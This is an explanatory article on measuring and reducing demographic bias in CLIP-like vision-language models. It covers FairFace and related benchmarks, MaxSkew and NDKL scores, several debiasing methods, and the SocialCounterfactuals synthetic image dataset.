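# Fine-tuning vision models on counterfactual synthetic images to reduce demographic bias, and whether the gains hold on real photographs

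## Demographic bias in vision models and the idea of counterfactual images

Many vision-language models, which process images and text together, link occupations and character traits to a person's apparent race or gender. Researchers have studied this most in CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption fits an image. In *They're All Doctors*, Abdel Magid, Wang and colleagues (2024) used CLIP to search FairFace, a collection of labelled face photographs, for "flight attendant", and it ranked women's faces first. The photographs are tight crops that show nothing about anyone's job, such as a uniform or an aircraft cabin, so the ranking can hardly reflect anything except what the model has learned about faces.

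One proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model briefly on generated images that differ only in the person's apparent race or gender. How CLIP learned the link partly determines whether the improvement holds on photographs of real people and how much the fine-tuning worsens performance on other tasks.

### How CLIP learns

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and the text encoder does the same for a caption. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), OpenAI's researchers describe training both together on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. At each step the encoders take in a batch of N pairs and compare every image with every caption, which gives an N-by-N grid of similarity scores. The correct pairings lie on the diagonal. Training pushes down a quantity called the contrastive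 loss, which for image i is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(I_i \cdot T_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(I_i \cdot T_j/\tau)}$$

Here I and T are the image and caption vectors, scaled to length one, and τ is a learned number that controls how sharply the loss separates close scores. The loss is small when an image is closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. A second, symmetric term does the same for each caption across all the images.

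This procedure does not define what a doctor is, so the model can lower its loss by using any image feature that helps identify the right caption, whether that feature is a stethoscope or a face.

The trained model has two common uses. In zero-shot classification, a user writes one caption per category ("a photo of a nurse", "a photo of a pilot") and picks the one that scores highest for a given image, with no further training. In retrieval, the user writes a single query and sorts a collection of images by score. Both uses rely on the same similarity score, so if it favours one group, both will be biased. This matters most for neutral queries, which name no race or gender and so give no reason to prefer one group over another.

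The direction of a model's bias can be hard to predict. OpenAI's researchers found that CLIP attached the labels "doctor" and "executive" more often to men. *Probing Intersectional Biases in Vision-Language Models with Counterfactual Examples* (Howard, Madasu and colleagues, 2023) reports a different pattern when generated pictures of doctors were searched with a neutral query. CLIP returned women of most races, but the only men it returned were White. Two similar models, SLIP and ALIP, strongly favoured men on the same pictures. The two CLIP findings do not strictly conflict, because the tasks and images differ and the later result rests on the top 12 pictures for a single occupation. They do suggest that a result for one word on one set of images may not generalise.

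### Where the link comes from

The usual explanation is that social bias is a kind of spurious correlation, a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) give this explanation in *SocialCounterfactuals* and describe such links as shortcuts. If most web pictures with "nurse" in the caption show women, a model can use a woman's face to predict the caption. This works well in training, but the model then applies the same association to faces that have nothing to do with nursing.

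For years, researchers had largely assumed this account without measuring it. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. LAION-400M is a public set of about 400 million image-caption pairs that developers have used to train open versions of CLIP. The team automatically labelled the perceived gender and perceived race or ethnicity of almost 200 million people detected across the whole set. A linear fit on how often each gender appears alongside a category in the captions predicts 60–70% of the gender bias in models trained on that data. This is a correlation and leaves 30–40% of the bias unexplained, but it makes the training data the obvious place to intervene. The same figure applies to Stable Diffusion, an image generator, which is a problem because researchers use generators of this kind to make the corrective images.

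Balancing the number of men and women in a dataset does not remove gender bias from the scenes they appear in. *Balancing the Picture* (Smith, Farinha and colleagues, 2023) examined COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs. Judging by their captions, 30,541 of the training images show men and 11,781 show women. Discarding images of men until the numbers matched would still leave mostly men in the sports scenes and mostly women in the kitchens. To measure how much the surroundings reveal, the team blacked out every person and trained a classifier to guess the missing person's gender. It reached an AUC of 63.4%, compared with 50% for random guessing and 71.9% for a classifier that saw the people. Much of the apparent gender information in these photographs therefore comes from the background.

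### Why real photographs fall short

To break the link between occupation and demographics, a dataset would have to show every occupation with every kind of person, in similar settings. *SocialCounterfactuals* covers 260 occupations, six races and two genders, so showing each combination just once would take 3,120 images. Hand-collected test sets are much smaller. VisoGender, for example, which covers gender and occupation, has 690 images.

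To isolate the effect of race or gender, even a large collection of photographs would have to match on everything else. Photographs of different people differ in background, clothing, pose, lighting and image quality, and these may vary along with race or gender. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, call this visual confounding. If a model treats two photographs differently, nobody can tell whether it responded to the person or to something else in the image, such as an office in the background. Abdel Magid and colleagues add that a doctor's dress and equipment vary between cultures, so some of these differences do not arise by chance in sampling. Labelling costs money and introduces the annotators' biases, and photographs of real people raise privacy concerns. Abdel Magid and colleagues conclude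 that building a matched collection is nearly impossible with data that researchers cannot construct or alter.

A counterfactual image is generated or edited to match another image in everything except a chosen attribute, such as apparent gender. A counterfactual set contains all the versions of one scene, one for each value of the attribute or combination of attributes. For example, a set might show the same construction worker as a White man, an Asian woman, a Middle Eastern man and so on. Such a set can be used to test a model. If CLIP scores the versions differently against "a photo of a construction worker", the person's appearance must account for the difference, provided the images match in every other respect. The set can also be used as training data. Every version has the same neutral caption, so apparent race and gender no longer help the model predict the caption.

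Editing skin tone, hair or facial features in an image changes a person's apparent race or gender, not their actual race or gender. In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) report a deeper objection, that social groups cannot act as a separable cause, and they limit their claims to observable features of a face. People also disagree about apparent race or ethnicity. When Girrbach and colleagues had two people label a sample of images by race or ethnicity, agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of about 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

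### Three ways of making the images

Counterfactual images usually come from a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a text prompt. Replacing "Hispanic female" with "Asian male" in a prompt for a picture of a doctor may change the background as well as the person. Prompt-to-Prompt limits these unwanted changes by copying the model's cross-attention maps, which determine which words influence which parts of the picture, from one generation into another. The two pictures then keep the same layout and differ mainly where the prompts differ. Howard and colleagues extended the technique from pairs to full sets, so that all 12 combinations of race and gender are generated together.

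Sharing maps across more steps makes the two images match more closely but leaves the generator less room to make the intended change. For *COCO-Counterfactuals*, Le, Lal and Howard swapped a noun in captions of everyday scenes and generated an image from each version. They made 100 candidate pairs of images for each pair of captions, varied the amount of sharing at random, and used CLIP to choose the best pair. Human annotators then picked the right caption for 79% of the images made from original captions, but for only 67% of those made from altered ones. The researchers suspect that the shared maps kept the altered images too close to the originals.

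Inpainting changes part of a finished picture. A segmentation model, which sorts pixels into categories, marks the hair, face, arms and legs, and an inpainting model redraws only that area to match a description of a new person. Abdel Magid and colleagues use this method on generated pictures. They leave clothes out of the marked area, but acknowledge that clothes and pose can hint at race or gender. Related editing methods work on real photographs. To test models rather than train them, Chen and colleagues took 48 photographs of people in six occupations and used an image editor to change only the face, making ten versions of each photograph across five races and two genders.

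Developers can also generate new, balanced images without matching them, for example by requesting equal numbers of smiling men, unsmiling men, smiling women and unsmiling women. Across the dataset, the label no longer predicts the group, which may be all that training needs. But any two images will differ in face, background, pose and light, so they are not true counterfactual pairs and cannot be used to isolate what a model responds to. The dataset is also balanced only on the attributes the developer thought to count. If the generator tends to put female doctors in wards and male doctors in offices, a developer who only checks that there are equal numbers of each will not notice.

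However they make the images, researchers usually use them for fine-tuning, which means further training an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. This is far cheaper than training a new model on hundreds of millions of better-balanced pairs, but it also changes the parameters that the model uses for everything else it does.

### Earlier work

Researchers used counterfactual images to study bias before the current generators existed. In 2019 Denton and colleagues tested a smile classifier with a generative adversarial network, or GAN (an image generator trained against a second network that tries to spot its fakes). They altered features such as age and makeup and checked whether the classifier's output changed when the mouth did not. They did not alter gender because they judged that a "male" direction in the generator would only combine stereotyped features, and they found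 that changing makeup sometimes changed hair or beards too. Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020), in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, used GAN images for training. They added 160,000 pairs of GAN faces to the real photographs in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. Each pair was designed to share the target label but differ in apparent gender. For the attributes with the most reliable labels, the gap between men and women in missed detections fell from 16.7 to 13.9 points on real test photographs, with error bars of about five points on each figure, while average precision fell from 83.9 to 83.0. Adding only the unpaired GAN images made fairness worse than using no synthetic images, perhaps because the generator had copied the skew of its own training data. In 2023 Smith and colleagues extended the approach from faces to whole scenes by editing the person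 in 3,973 COCO photographs into a male and a female version against an unchanged background. They used these contrast sets to measure bias in CLIP-like models, not to train them.

### Three separate claims

Papers on fine-tuning with counterfactual images tend not to separate three claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that fine-tuning reduces bias on held-out synthetic images, meaning generated images that the model did not see in training. But these test images come from the same generator as the training images and have similar lighting, texture and composition, so a model could become less biased on generated images of doctors and remain as biased as before on photographs of them.

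It is a stronger claim that bias decreases on real photographs, because the reduction must hold despite domain shift, the difference between a model's training images and its test images. Smith and colleagues warned of this gap between synthetic and real images. They also warned of "stacking biases", where the generator's own stereotypes, such as pink clothes for a more feminine person, enter the data meant to remove them. A result on cropped faces also may not carry over to photographs of people in kitchens or on sports fields, where the background provides additional clues.

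The remaining claim is that the model stays as capable as before. Low bias is not evidence of this, because a model that ranked pictures at random would favour no group in the long run but would be useless for search. Smith and colleagues tested a version of CLIP from which earlier researchers had removed the parts of the vector most closely tied to gender. It showed the least bias of the models they tested on real COCO photographs, but its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising 1,000 kinds of object, was 60.1%, compared with 63.2% for the original.

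## FairFace and the bias scores computed on real photographs

To find out whether a model's bias falls on photographs as well as on generated images, researchers need pictures of real people labeled by race and gender. A common choice is FairFace, a set of 108,501 face photographs. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) built it to provide better training data, before models like CLIP existed. About 80% of the faces in most large public face datasets had lighter skin, and classifiers trained on such data made more mistakes on everyone else. FairFace balanced the racial groups to reduce this disparity, and it helped. On outside photographs from Twitter, news sites and protests, a gender classifier trained on FairFace was right 95.7% of the time, compared with 90.4% for one trained on UTKFace, an older and smaller set. A classifier trained on only 9,000 FairFace images was still right 92.6% of the time,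 so size alone does not explain the gap.

### How the faces got their labels

Most of the faces in FairFace come from a large public archive of Flickr photographs, with some from Twitter and online newspapers. Kärkkäinen and Joo ran a face detector over the images instead of searching for phrases such as "Asian boy", because these searches tend to return stereotypical faces or celebrities. They labelled 7,125 random faces, used these to estimate the racial mix of each country's photographs, and adjusted how many images they drew from each country. Once they had enough White faces, they stopped sampling from the United States and Europe. They accepted faces as small as 50 by 50 pixels.

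Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged the race, gender and age group of each face. If at least two agreed, their answer became the label. If all three differed, three new workers judged the image, which was dropped if they could not agree either. Kärkkäinen and Joo then trained a classifier on these labels and checked by hand every image where the classifier disagreed with the workers. The people in the photographs had no input, so the labels reflect how others saw them.

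The seven race groups are White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. Kärkkäinen and Joo started from the US Census Bureau's categories, split off groups that they thought looked clearly distinct, and dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found very few examples. They treated Latino as a race that annotators can judge from a face, although others often class it as an ethnicity. They decided against skin colour, which a program can measure without annotators, because it changes with lighting, varies widely within each group and does not separate some groups, such as East Asian and White.

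Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, used FairFace to test vision-language models for bias. They wrote neutral queries such as "a photo of a smart person", using opposed adjectives like good and evil or lawful and criminal, and had CLIP rank the faces by how well each fitted the query. Their paper wrongly describes the FairFace images as GAN-generated and commends the dataset for protecting privacy. The images are photographs of real people. Their licences allow reuse, but a photographer can license a picture without the consent of the person in it.

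### Other collections of real photographs

UTKFace is the benchmark most similar to FairFace. It has over 20,000 faces from older datasets and web searches, with only five racial labels: White, Black, Asian, Indian and Others. The remaining benchmarks show more than a face. PATA shows people in scenes, and VisoGender shows people at work. FACET's photographs often show the whole body and are labeled for 52 occupations and for apparent gender, age and skin tone.

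On VisoGender and FACET, a query about occupation can have a right answer, because a uniform or a tool may show what the person does. Researchers can therefore test whether a model recognises female doctors as reliably as male ones. FairFace and UTKFace do not allow that test and can only show whether a model scores some faces higher than others when nothing in the photographs justifies the difference.

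### Skew, MaxSkew and NDKL

The usual scores come from job search. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems with Application to LinkedIn Talent Search*, devised them to check whether recruiters' search results represented men and women in the desired proportions. Take the top K results for a query. Let $p_a$ be the share of those results that belongs to group a, and $q_a$ the share that the group ought to have. Then

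$$\text{Skew}_a@K = \ln\frac{p_a}{q_a}, \qquad \text{MaxSkew}@K = \max_a \,\text{Skew}_a@K$$

Skew is positive for an over-represented group and negative for an under-represented one. MaxSkew is the skew of the most over-represented group. It cannot be negative, because if one group has less than its share, another must have more.

If half the faces in a gallery are women and the target is an equal split, a gender MaxSkew of 0.26 means that the favoured gender fills $0.5 \times e^{0.26}$ of the top places, or about 65%. At 0.13, it fills about 57%, so halving the score roughly halves the distance from an even split. This calculation requires the natural logarithm, which Geyik and colleagues use in their definition. However, their worked example, in which men have half their desired share, gives the base-10 value of −0.3 instead of the natural-log value of −0.69.

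The score depends heavily on the target. Geyik and colleagues let the user choose it, for example based on the make-up of the qualified candidates or a legal requirement. Researchers using FairFace often set equal shares as the target. Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024) do this in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*. They set K at 1,000 and average MaxSkew over all the queries, as described in their supplementary materials. Opposite biases do not cancel in this average. If one query favours men by 0.2 and another favours women by 0.2, the mean is 0.2, which does not show the direction of either bias.

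A model can also score well on gender and race separately but poorly on the two combined. If a search returned only White women and Black men in equal numbers, the gender score would be zero, the best possible. Berg and colleagues list the lack of such intersectional analysis as a limitation of their study.

NDKL looks at the whole ranking instead of one cut-off. At each position i it compares the mix of groups among the first i results, $D_i$, with the desired mix D, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

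$$\text{NDKL} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}\,\sum_a D_i(a)\ln\frac{D_i(a)}{D(a)}, \qquad Z=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

N is the length of the ranking. The weight is 1 at the first position, a half at the third and about a tenth at the thousandth, so an imbalance near the top raises the score most. NDKL can't reach zero with two groups, because the first result alone is always 100% one gender. It also doesn't show which gender the ranking favors.

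Worst-group accuracy answers a different question, and it needs a correct label y for each image as well as a group a:

$$\text{WGA} = \min_{y,\,a}\; P(\hat{y} = y \mid y, a)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's prediction. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) tested a version of CLIP on FACET. It recognised 37.2% of male doctors and 13.4% of female doctors, and misclassified 78.2% of the female doctors as nurses. Accuracy across all doctors is about 25%, which hides how badly the model does on women. FairFace has no occupation labels, so it can't be used to compute this score for occupations.

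### What a random ranking scores

A ranking made without regard to race or gender would still score above zero on MaxSkew, because a random sample is rarely exactly even. Ordinary sampling theory gives the score expected from chance alone.

If a large gallery has equal numbers of men and women and K = 1,000, the share of men in a random top 1,000 has a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{K})$, or 0.0158. Its average distance from one half is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times the standard deviation, or 0.0126. MaxSkew is positive whichever group is overrepresented, so its expected value is about ln(1 + 2 × 0.0126), or 0.025.

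With seven equal groups, each group would fill about 143 of the 1,000 places on average. The largest will typically have about 16 more by chance (1.35 times the square root of 143, where 1.35 is the expected maximum of seven standard normal draws), so the floor is about ln(159/143), or 0.11.

When K is small, MaxSkew can be well above zero even if the images are drawn at random. Some studies retrieve 12 images from a gallery with 12 combinations of race and gender. The target is then one image per group, and MaxSkew is the logarithm of the number of images from the most common group. In a random draw, that number is two 31% of the time, three 52% of the time and four 14% of the time, and the average MaxSkew is 1.02.

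| Groups | K | Expected MaxSkew of a random ranking | Highest possible MaxSkew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 genders | 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.69 |
| 7 races | 1,000 | 0.11 | 1.95 |
| 12 race-gender combinations | 12 | 1.02 | 2.48 |

Using a gallery of about 10,000 images instead of an unlimited one lowers the first two floors by around 5%. Averaging over more queries makes the estimate steadier but does not lower the floor, because each query's value is zero or more.

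For gender on FairFace, the floor for MaxSkew is higher than the table suggests. According to *Improving Bias in Facial Attribute Classification* (2024), 53% of the faces are men. A random ranking would reproduce that share and score about ln(0.53/0.50), or 0.06, against a target of 50%. A method that cuts MaxSkew from 0.22 to 0.08 therefore reduces the raw score by 64% but removes nearly 90% of the excess above this floor. Any further reduction below 0.08 would mostly reflect the make-up of the gallery.

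Scores from different papers are also hard to compare directly. For the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, Berg and colleagues report a gender MaxSkew of 0.185 on FairFace, while Zhang and colleagues report 0.138. For ViT-B/16 on UTKFace, they report 0.034 and 0.114 respectively. The two teams used different test splits, and possibly different queries, so models can only be compared safely within the same set-up.

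### Lower bias through lost information

A cropped face gives no reason to rank one person above another, so a random ranking of FairFace is ideal, and a model can improve its bias score by losing useful information. Berg and colleagues saw this when they tested CLIP-clip, a method that deletes the parts of CLIP's vectors that reveal most about gender. As they deleted more, gender MaxSkew fell from 0.233 to 0.122, 0.073 and then 0.056, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.4%, 64.6% and then 55.8%. In a Flickr search test, the original model put the right photograph in the top five 85.9% of the time, and the most heavily cut model did so 63.7% of the time. That model's MaxSkew of 0.056, the best of the four, is about what a random ranking of FairFace would get against an equal split.

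Their own method keeps CLIP's parameters fixed and learns two extra tokens, or word-like vectors, to place in front of each query. A small classifier predicts a person's gender from CLIP's scores, and training adjusts the tokens to make those predictions fail. This cut MaxSkew to 0.073, but the Flickr figure dropped to 64.2%. Much of that loss came from adding the tokens, since two blank tokens lowered the figure to 70.1% before any training. When the team added ordinary training on captioned photographs, MaxSkew was 0.113 and the Flickr figure rose to 88.5%. That figure somewhat overstates the recovery, since the captioned photographs also came from Flickr and the same training without debiasing reached 90.6%.

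Zhang and colleagues call the problem over-debiasing. They compared CLIP-clip with Biased-prompts, a method that Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*. Biased-prompts needs no training or images. It uses pairs of prompts to find the directions in the text vectors that encode gender, then projects them out. The table shows gender MaxSkew on FairFace, then ImageNet accuracy, for four sizes of CLIP.

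| Image encoder | Original CLIP | CLIP-clip | Biased-prompts | Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 0.138; 63.39% | 0.107; 59.62% | 0.094; 60.37% | 0.090; 62.52% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.218; 68.31% | 0.103; 68.00% | 0.161; 65.07% | 0.080; 68.05% |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.185; 75.55% | 0.119; 75.26% | 0.191; 73.24% | 0.106; 75.40% |
| ViT-H/14 | 0.193; 77.95% | 0.139; 76.35% | 0.172; 77.53% | 0.138; 77.67% |

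CLIP-clip and Biased-prompts both reduced accuracy, but by amounts that varied between models. CLIP-clip lowered the accuracy of ViT-B/32 by almost four points for a modest gain in fairness, yet it halved the bias of ViT-B/16 with almost no loss of accuracy. Biased-prompts lowered the accuracy of ViT-L/14 by more than two points and slightly increased its bias. For age, it raised the MaxSkew of ViT-B/16 from 0.657 to 0.777 and also lowered accuracy.

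Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to a mismatch between images and text. Editing only one of them makes matching images and captions less aligned. CLIP-clip edits both, but it deletes the same positions from each, which assumes that gender is encoded in the same positions in both. Their tests suggest that it isn't, since they found a significant link between men and careers in the image vectors, but significant links concerning gender and science, and race, in the text vectors.

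Their remedy freezes CLIP and trains a small add-on network, BA, to estimate the biased part of any vector, which they then subtract. For a text t with CLIP vector f(t), the corrected vector is

$$\bar{\phi}(t) = f(t) - \text{BA}(f(t))$$

and the same operation applies to images. Two objectives guide the training. One asks the biased parts of a matching image and caption to show the same pattern of similarity to a large store of recent examples, so that the network removes corresponding things from both sides. The other uses counterfactual text. It swaps "male" for "female" in a caption and asks the corrected vector to match images in the way the original caption did. The team considered generating counterfactual images too, but decided against it because of the computing cost and because generated images may not be faithful to the request.

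The method kept ImageNet accuracy within a point of the original in all four gender tests. The alignment step contributes less to its advantage than the explanation implies. When Zhang and colleagues removed that step for ViT-B/16, MaxSkew rose only from 0.080 to 0.095 and accuracy fell by 0.2 points. When they removed the counterfactual step, MaxSkew rose to 0.167. Gender debiasing also reduced performance outside ImageNet, lowering the share of COCO searches that found the right photograph in the top five from 58.3% to 56.8%.

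A more serious doubt is that the gains may not carry over to other photographs. The add-on for ViT-B/16, trained on FairFace faces, cut gender MaxSkew by 63% on held-out FairFace faces but by only 7% on FACET, from 0.478 to 0.446. CLIP-clip did not change the FACET score. Part of this may be because MaxSkew is measured against an equal-share target, so a gallery with more men than women keeps the score high whatever the model does. Among FACET's craftsmen, for example, Yasser and colleagues counted 598 men and 158 women, so even a flawless search for craftsmen would score about 0.46. Still, a large gain on cropped faces is weak evidence of a gain on whole scenes. Gains can fail to transfer even between two sets of faces. Training the largest model on UTKFace to reduce racial bias raised its race MaxSkew on FairFace from 0.538 to 0.761.

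To judge fairness and usefulness together, Zhang and colleagues propose a combined score, ABLE, the harmonic mean of ImageNet accuracy and $e^{-\text{MaxSkew}}$:

$$\text{ABLE} = \frac{2}{\dfrac{1}{\text{accuracy}} + \dfrac{1}{e^{-\text{MaxSkew}}}}$$

A model that ranked at random would score close to zero because it would have almost no accuracy. But the score is a poor guide to fairness across models of different sizes. With two genders, the fairness term can never fall below 0.5, so accuracy tends to dominate. The ViT-H/14 without debiasing scores 80.1 and the debiased ViT-B/16 scores 78.4, although the larger model's gender MaxSkew is more than twice as high. And because ImageNet tests objects, a model could lose much of its ability to recognize attributes of people, such as expression or age, with little effect on that accuracy. It is safest to report bias and several kinds of accuracy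 separately.

### Debiasing without generated images

None of the methods so far use generated images, and fine-tuning on counterfactual images has to do at least as well as they do. Most of them learn from labelled faces, often from the same dataset used to test them. Pang, Qiao and colleagues try to avoid this with *CABIN*, a method presented at the IJCAI conference in 2025. They train a small network on 10 million ordinary image-caption pairs from LAION-400M to turn a caption's vector into the vector of a matching image. They then feed it "a photo of a male nurse" and "a photo of a female nurse". The difference between the two outputs gives a direction for gender in the image space, and CABIN removes that direction from each real image's vector.

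A final step averages the predictions over the demographic groups, following a formula from causal inference. In the equations as printed, the prediction inside that average does not depend on the group, so averaging leaves it unchanged. The method's effect therefore seems to come from removing the gender direction.

For ViT-B/32, CABIN lowered gender MaxSkew from 0.40 to 0.25 on FairFace, from 0.34 to 0.18 on PATA and from 0.35 to 0.13 on FACET. ImageNet accuracy fell only slightly, from 58.9% to 58.6%. DeAR, an earlier method that, unlike CABIN, trains on faces, did slightly better on FairFace with 0.22, tied on PATA and did worse on FACET with 0.18. This is what one would expect if training on faces helps most with faces.

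These numbers are not on the same scale as the ones above, even where the scores share a name. Pang and colleagues count the images whose best similarity score passes 0.5, rather than taking the top 1,000 results, and compare each group's share of those images with its share of the dataset. Their printed formula also inverts the usual fraction, so a positive value would mean under-representation, although they describe it as over-representation. The before-and-after comparison is informative, but a CABIN score of 0.25 does not mean that 64% of the top results are of one gender.

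Yasser and colleagues looked for the bias inside CLIP's image encoder, in its attention heads, components that each gather a certain kind of information from across the picture. They examined the 384 heads of a ViT-L/14 model and picked out four, all in the last few layers, that seemed to carry information about gender. They replaced the output of each of these four heads with its average over all images, so that it no longer varied with the photograph. They measured bias on FACET with Cramér's V, which is 0 if the model's guesses are distributed the same way for men and women and 1 if gender and guess are completely associated. It fell from 0.381 to 0.362, and accuracy rose from 64.3% to 64.7%. Doing the same to ten random selections of heads from the same layers had, on average, no effect on the bias.

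The overall change is small, but the change for doctors is large. The share of female doctors whom the model recognised rose from 13.4% to 29.6%, mostly from switching off a single head in the last layer. But accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4 points because the model mislabelled more of them as doctors. Yasser and colleagues conclude that switching off heads can diagnose bias but not cure it, since it can shift the bias from one occupation to another. The same approach did almost nothing for age. Yasser and colleagues also chose the cut-offs for selecting heads by checking which cut-offs reduced the bias score on the same images. This may exaggerate the improvement, although the random comparison partly offsets the problem.

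In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) compare cases where the model overcomes a misleading cue with cases where it does not. They use this comparison to find the heads that carry the cue, which they neutralise, and the heads that carry the correct answer, which they strengthen. On tests of background and gender bias, they report worst-group accuracy more than 50% better than other methods that need no training. The paper, which appeared at ICML in 2026 as *Locate then Correct*, includes FairFace among its tests, but its main gender benchmark consists of generated pictures of people at work. Such repairs may be hard to get right, because Madasu, Lal and Howard find in *Pruning the Paradox* that CLIP's most informative heads both improve its performance and amplify its bias.

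### The objection to the labels

All these scores depend on labels that many people find crude. FairFace assigns each person one of two genders and one of seven races based on appearance alone. Berg and colleagues themselves call binary gender a harmful assumption that future work should remove.

The FairFace paper provides evidence that some of its racial categories are hard to see in a face. When Kärkkäinen and Joo tested their race classifier on photographs from outside the dataset, it agreed with human annotators on 92.8% of White faces but only 37.6% of Southeast Asian faces and 24.7% of Latino faces. The gap may partly reflect weaknesses in the classifier, but it still suggests that a race MaxSkew score on FairFace depends on category boundaries that other annotators might draw differently.

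But an audit needs some labels. Without them, nobody could calculate how many of the top results were women, and the bias would persist unmeasured. Perceived labels also suit this purpose better than they might suit others, because the model, too, works only from a person's appearance. If CLIP ranks people lower because they look like women, the audit needs to record how they look. Kärkkäinen and Joo add that leaving major groups out of a dataset is itself a strong form of discrimination.

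Random labelling errors usually make bias look smaller. If 65% of the top results are men and annotators mislabel 5% of each gender, the measured share of men would be 63.5%, and MaxSkew would be 0.24 instead of 0.26. This error is tolerable for gender, but it could be much larger for racial groups that annotators often confuse, and a low score might partly reflect poor labels. Systematic errors could raise or lower the score, for instance if annotators tend to label a person in a certain pose as a man and the model also responds to that pose.

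Extra categories help only if they contain enough images. FACET has a non-binary label, but Yasser and colleagues found only 55 such images among the 25,416 they used, and no more than ten in any occupation. They required at least 20 images per group for a statistical test, so they had to leave non-binary people out and compare only men and women.

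## SocialCounterfactuals: 171,000 generated images tested on PATA and VisoGender

SocialCounterfactuals, a dataset of 170,832 generated images from Intel Labs, is one of the largest attempts to reduce bias with counterfactual images. Howard and colleagues presented it at the CVPR conference in 2024. They used it to measure bias in six vision-language models and fine-tune three of them, then tested one of the fine-tuned models on real photographs. Two of the researchers later reused the images to study models that write text about pictures, in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (2024).

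### From captions to images

Each image starts from a caption with a prefix, two attributes and an occupation, such as "A photo of an Asian female doctor". The captions draw on four prefixes, 260 occupations, six races, two genders and five physical characteristics (skinny, obese, young, old and tattooed). Each pairing of a prefix with an occupation has 12 captions that combine race and gender, 10 that combine physical characteristic and gender, and 30 that combine physical characteristic and race. This comes to 54,080 captions in 3,120 counterfactual sets.

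Howard and colleagues also tried personality traits and religions but dropped both after looking at the results. Stable Diffusion struggled to depict the traits. It produced almost the same picture for "Christian", "Atheist" and "Agnostic", and its pictures for the other religions differed mainly in the person's race.

Stable Diffusion generated the images in each set together, with shared cross-attention maps. As with *COCO-Counterfactuals*, the team made 100 versions of each set, sharing the maps for a randomly chosen proportion of the denoising steps, from 10% to 90%. This produced 312,000 candidate sets, containing 5.4 million images.

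### Three filters

The first filter used CLIP to require a similarity of at least 0.2 between each image and its own caption, and between the images in a set. It removed 93% of the sets. An off-the-shelf classifier for sexual and other unsafe content then removed about 1% of the remainder.

The last filter checked whether CLIP could recognise the intended attributes. For gender, CLIP compared each image with "a female person" and "a male person", and the intended caption had to score higher. A race-gender set passed only if CLIP got the gender right in all 12 images and the race right in at least nine. The team labelled 100 sets of each kind by hand and chose thresholds that closely matched their own decisions. Some thresholds were very loose. In the sets of 30, CLIP had to recognise the physical characteristic in only eight images, while random guessing among the five characteristics would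 get six right on average.

| Attributes varied | Images per set | Sets generated | After CLIP similarity filter | After unsafe-content filter | After attribute filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and gender | 12 | 104,000 | 13,147 | 13,035 | 7,936 |
| Physical characteristic and gender | 10 | 104,000 | 7,254 | 7,149 | 5,052 |
| Physical characteristic and race | 30 | 104,000 | 958 | 932 | 836 |
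| Total | | 312,000 | 21,359 | 21,116 | 13,824 |

About 4% of the sets remained, and 102 of the 260 occupations, including midwife and maid, had none left. In the sample the team examined, Stable Diffusion produced no men in either job. The dataset therefore lacks some of the occupations that the generator stereotypes most, and a model like CLIP may well be strongly biased on those same occupations.

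### Checking the images by hand

The team checked 1,200 race-gender images, 100 for each combination, to see whether each showed the person and occupation in its caption. Before the last filter, 90.8% matched their captions. The most common fault was an unclear gender (5.2% of images), usually because the person faced away. Stable Diffusion failed to produce a woman in 12% of the images meant to show Middle Eastern women, but never failed to produce a Middle Eastern man. After the last filter, 97.5% of images matched their captions (99% for men and 96% for women).

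This check did not cover the sets with physical characteristics. It also compared each image with its caption, not with the other images in its set, so a set could pass without being counterfactual. For example, Howard and colleagues noticed that "football player" produced American football for White, Black and Latino people but soccer for Indian, Asian and Middle Eastern people. Football players are still in the final dataset, and a model that scores images of one sport higher would seem biased toward the races shown playing it.

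Many office jobs also look alike, with accountants, brokers and mathematicians all shown as people in formal clothes. The team argues that this should not distort the bias scores much, because it scores each occupation separately. The similarity could matter more in training, where the contrastive loss pushes the model to separate a banker from a mathematician even if nothing visible distinguishes them.

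### Fine-tuning and the test on new occupations

The team fine-tuned CLIP, ALIP and another vision-language model, FLAVA, on each of the three types of set, which gave nine models. They trained each model for one epoch, with a batch size of 32 and a learning rate between 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 9 × 10⁻⁶. The training images covered 80% of the occupations, and the team kept the other 20% for testing. A model therefore could not do well just by learning that doctors in this dataset are equally often men and women. But the test images came from the same generator and passed the same filters as the training images.

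The paper does not specify whether the training captions were neutral. The dataset's own captions name the person's race and gender. Even with those captions, training could weaken the link between appearance and occupation, because each occupation appears equally often with every group. A person's face would help the model predict "Asian" or "female" but not "doctor".

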